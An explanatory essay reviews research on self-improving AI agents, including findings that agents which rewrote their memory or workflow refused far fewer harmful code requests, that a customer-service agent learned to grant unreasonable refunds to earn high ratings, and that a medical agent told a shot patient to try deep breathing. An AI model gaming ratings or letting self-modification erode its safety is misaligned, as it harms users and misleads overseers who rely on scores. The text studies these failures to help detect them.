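So far the score has measured the right thing. If it leaves something out, both loops can improve it while the agent becomes worse in other ways. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of agents before and after they had changed their own memory, workflow, tools or weights to perform better. One agent summarised lessons from three rounds of fixing software bugs. Another spent 20 iterations rearranging the workflow by which it writes code. Both then received requests for harmful code, with these results in per cent:

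| Change | Measure | Before | After | After a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The memory and workflow rows are not comparable because the two agents used different models. The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best, which tends to help with ordinary programming. Given a harmful request, it could choose the most complete answer, such as a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. In the memory result, the refusals may have weakened because of the lessons themselves, or because any long text about code would have had that effect. A test with unrelated programming text of the same length would show which explanation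 is right.

A single event can cause the damage. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested a customer-service agent that stored its past interactions and the ratings it received, using ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. With only ten test queries, the size of the collapse is uncertain, but one can trace the rule to that refund in the logs.

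Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past experiences by hand, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. Seven leading models of 2025 followed the shortcut in about 72% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. One medical agent that had learned that reassurance earned good ratings told a patient who had been shot to try deep breathing. Because the histories were written to contain a tempting shortcut, the 72% measures how easily such a memory misleads a model, not how often such memories arise in use. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the figure to 51%.

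Updating the weights led to a different kind of decline. Models that trained on programming tasks they had generated themselves became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

An error in memory, such as the rule about refunds, becomes harder to remove once the slow loop has trained it into the weights. Experience Funnel waits for a behaviour to prove useful over several versions of the text, but that would not stop the refund rule, because refunds would get high ratings every time.

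### Finding the component at fault

After an agent fails, its final score is often a poor guide to what it should change. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could build a software tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The tool itself was insecure in 34.5% of all second tasks, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Rewriting the tool would therefore have helped with only about half of the failures.

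Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, Hu (2026) tested a method that accumulates advice in an agent's prompt while the agent meets each task only once. On Toolathlon, a varied set of difficult software-tool tasks, the method did not consistently beat an agent that never adapted. Hu then ran an automated audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed, checking the benchmark's internal files and the agents' recorded actions. The audit found problems connected with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and evidence of a fault in the agent as well in 35. The other 39 gave the agent nothing clear to learn from. Because Hu audited only tasks with frequent failures, these figures do not show how common such defects are in Toolathlon as a whole.

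An agent that revised its prompt after each of those failures would fill it with advice about problems it did not cause. The thesis has some evidence that accumulating advice can do harm. When Hu gave the prompt optimiser its own memory, a smaller model ended up with much more advice and performed worse.

Developers can check some components separately. If a known correct answer fails the test, the test is at fault. If a correct reply from the model passes the test only when someone extracts the answer by hand, the parser is at fault. When both the code and the prompt have changed, testing the four combinations of old and new versions separates their effects. Suppose that the scores are:

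| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 70% | 76% |
| New code | 66% | 75% |

An agent that compares only the old prompt and code with the new prompt and code measures a gain of five points and keeps both changes. The table shows that the new code lowers the score with either prompt, so the agent should keep only the new prompt. This conclusion holds only if the differences are larger than the noise in the test.

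*Live-Evo*, the forecasting agent that solves each task with and without its memory, automates part of this. Zhang and colleagues add the difference between the two scores to the weight of every memory retrieved for the task, and memories with low weights gradually drop out of use. The agent retrieves up to five memories at a time, and all receive the same credit. A misleading memory retrieved with four useful ones therefore gains weight whenever the group helps, and would lose weight only after appearing in groups that do harm.

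### Comparing with a fresh start

*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested what happens when an agent repairs a failed task and keeps the repaired record as a memory for the next task. The study used 100 pairs of related tasks from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting work. With no memory, the agent completed 42 of the second tasks. With the full history of the failed first attempt, it completed 23, and with the history of the repaired attempt, it completed 67.

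If the slow loop compared only the two versions of the memory, it would measure a gain of 44 successes from the repair. Compared with a fresh start, the gain is 25. The repair changed 46 tasks from failure to success, but the agent had already solved 22 of them with no memory, so in those cases the repair only undid the damage done by the faulty memory. The 100 tasks come from a few families, so the result is less certain than it would be if they were unrelated.

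The advantage did not appear on APEX, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting work. In one version of the experiment, the agent solved 47 of 100 tasks from a fresh start and 45 with either form of the full history. Having the first task accepted therefore did not guarantee that its record would help with the next. In one case, the repaired record listed full-year discounting as approved by the user, but the new task required mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both answers and submitted the wrong one.

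The ThinkingBox memories helped mostly with procedure. The agent had to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, and violations fell from 55 with the failed history to 2 with the repaired one. This rule still applied to the next customer, while a choice made for one customer might not. Zhang and Lin conclude that every memory update should be compared with a fresh start as well as with the previous version.

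### What the remedies can and can't correct

Testing a structure with the fast loop's changes removed reveals defects that those changes hide. Like the fresh-start comparison, it also measures what the fast loop adds. But it cannot be the only test. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, it would give every imperfect organism the same score, removing the differences that guided evolution. It would also reject weights that work well with the prompt they were trained with, like those from Fast-Slow Training.

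Letting the fast loop settle before comparing structures prevents the opposite error, rejecting good code because of an old prompt. How long this takes depends on which structures are compared. In the earlier example, both loops minimise (x − 2y)² + (y − 3)². If x closes a tenth of its gap at each step, the loss after a jump to y = 3 falls below the original 9 after seven steps. But the slow loop has to wait 15 steps to rank y = 3 above a jump to y = 2, whose settled loss is 1. An agent may therefore tell quite early that new code beats the old, but still need much more prompt search to choose between two new versions.

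Settling also gives the fast loop more opportunity to hide differences between structures, so the two remedies conflict. One way to combine them is to use Mayley's cost term and judge each structure by its settled score minus a penalty for the work of reaching and maintaining that score. Suppose two versions of the code tie on settled score at 85%, but one needs two rounds of prompt revision for each new customer and the other needs twelve. At 1,000 model calls per round, the second version uses a million more calls for every 100 customers.

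Test data must also be kept out of the fast loop. If the agent has tuned its prompt on the test questions, the slow loop will favour code that leaves more room for memorised answers. When *Live-Evo* solves a task badly, it writes a new memory, tests it on the same task, and stores it if the score improves. The outcome is known by then, so a memory that reflects it can pass without being useful for any other task. Testing the memory on a later question would be stricter.

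Fresh questions do not help if the score itself is wrong. The refund rule would earn high ratings from new customers just as it did from old ones. Shao and colleagues found the damage because they used a safety test that had played no part in improving the agents. A developer could require every structural change to pass such a test, and the workflow that cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% would have failed it. For consolidation, the test has to come before training, while the faulty memory is still easy to delete.
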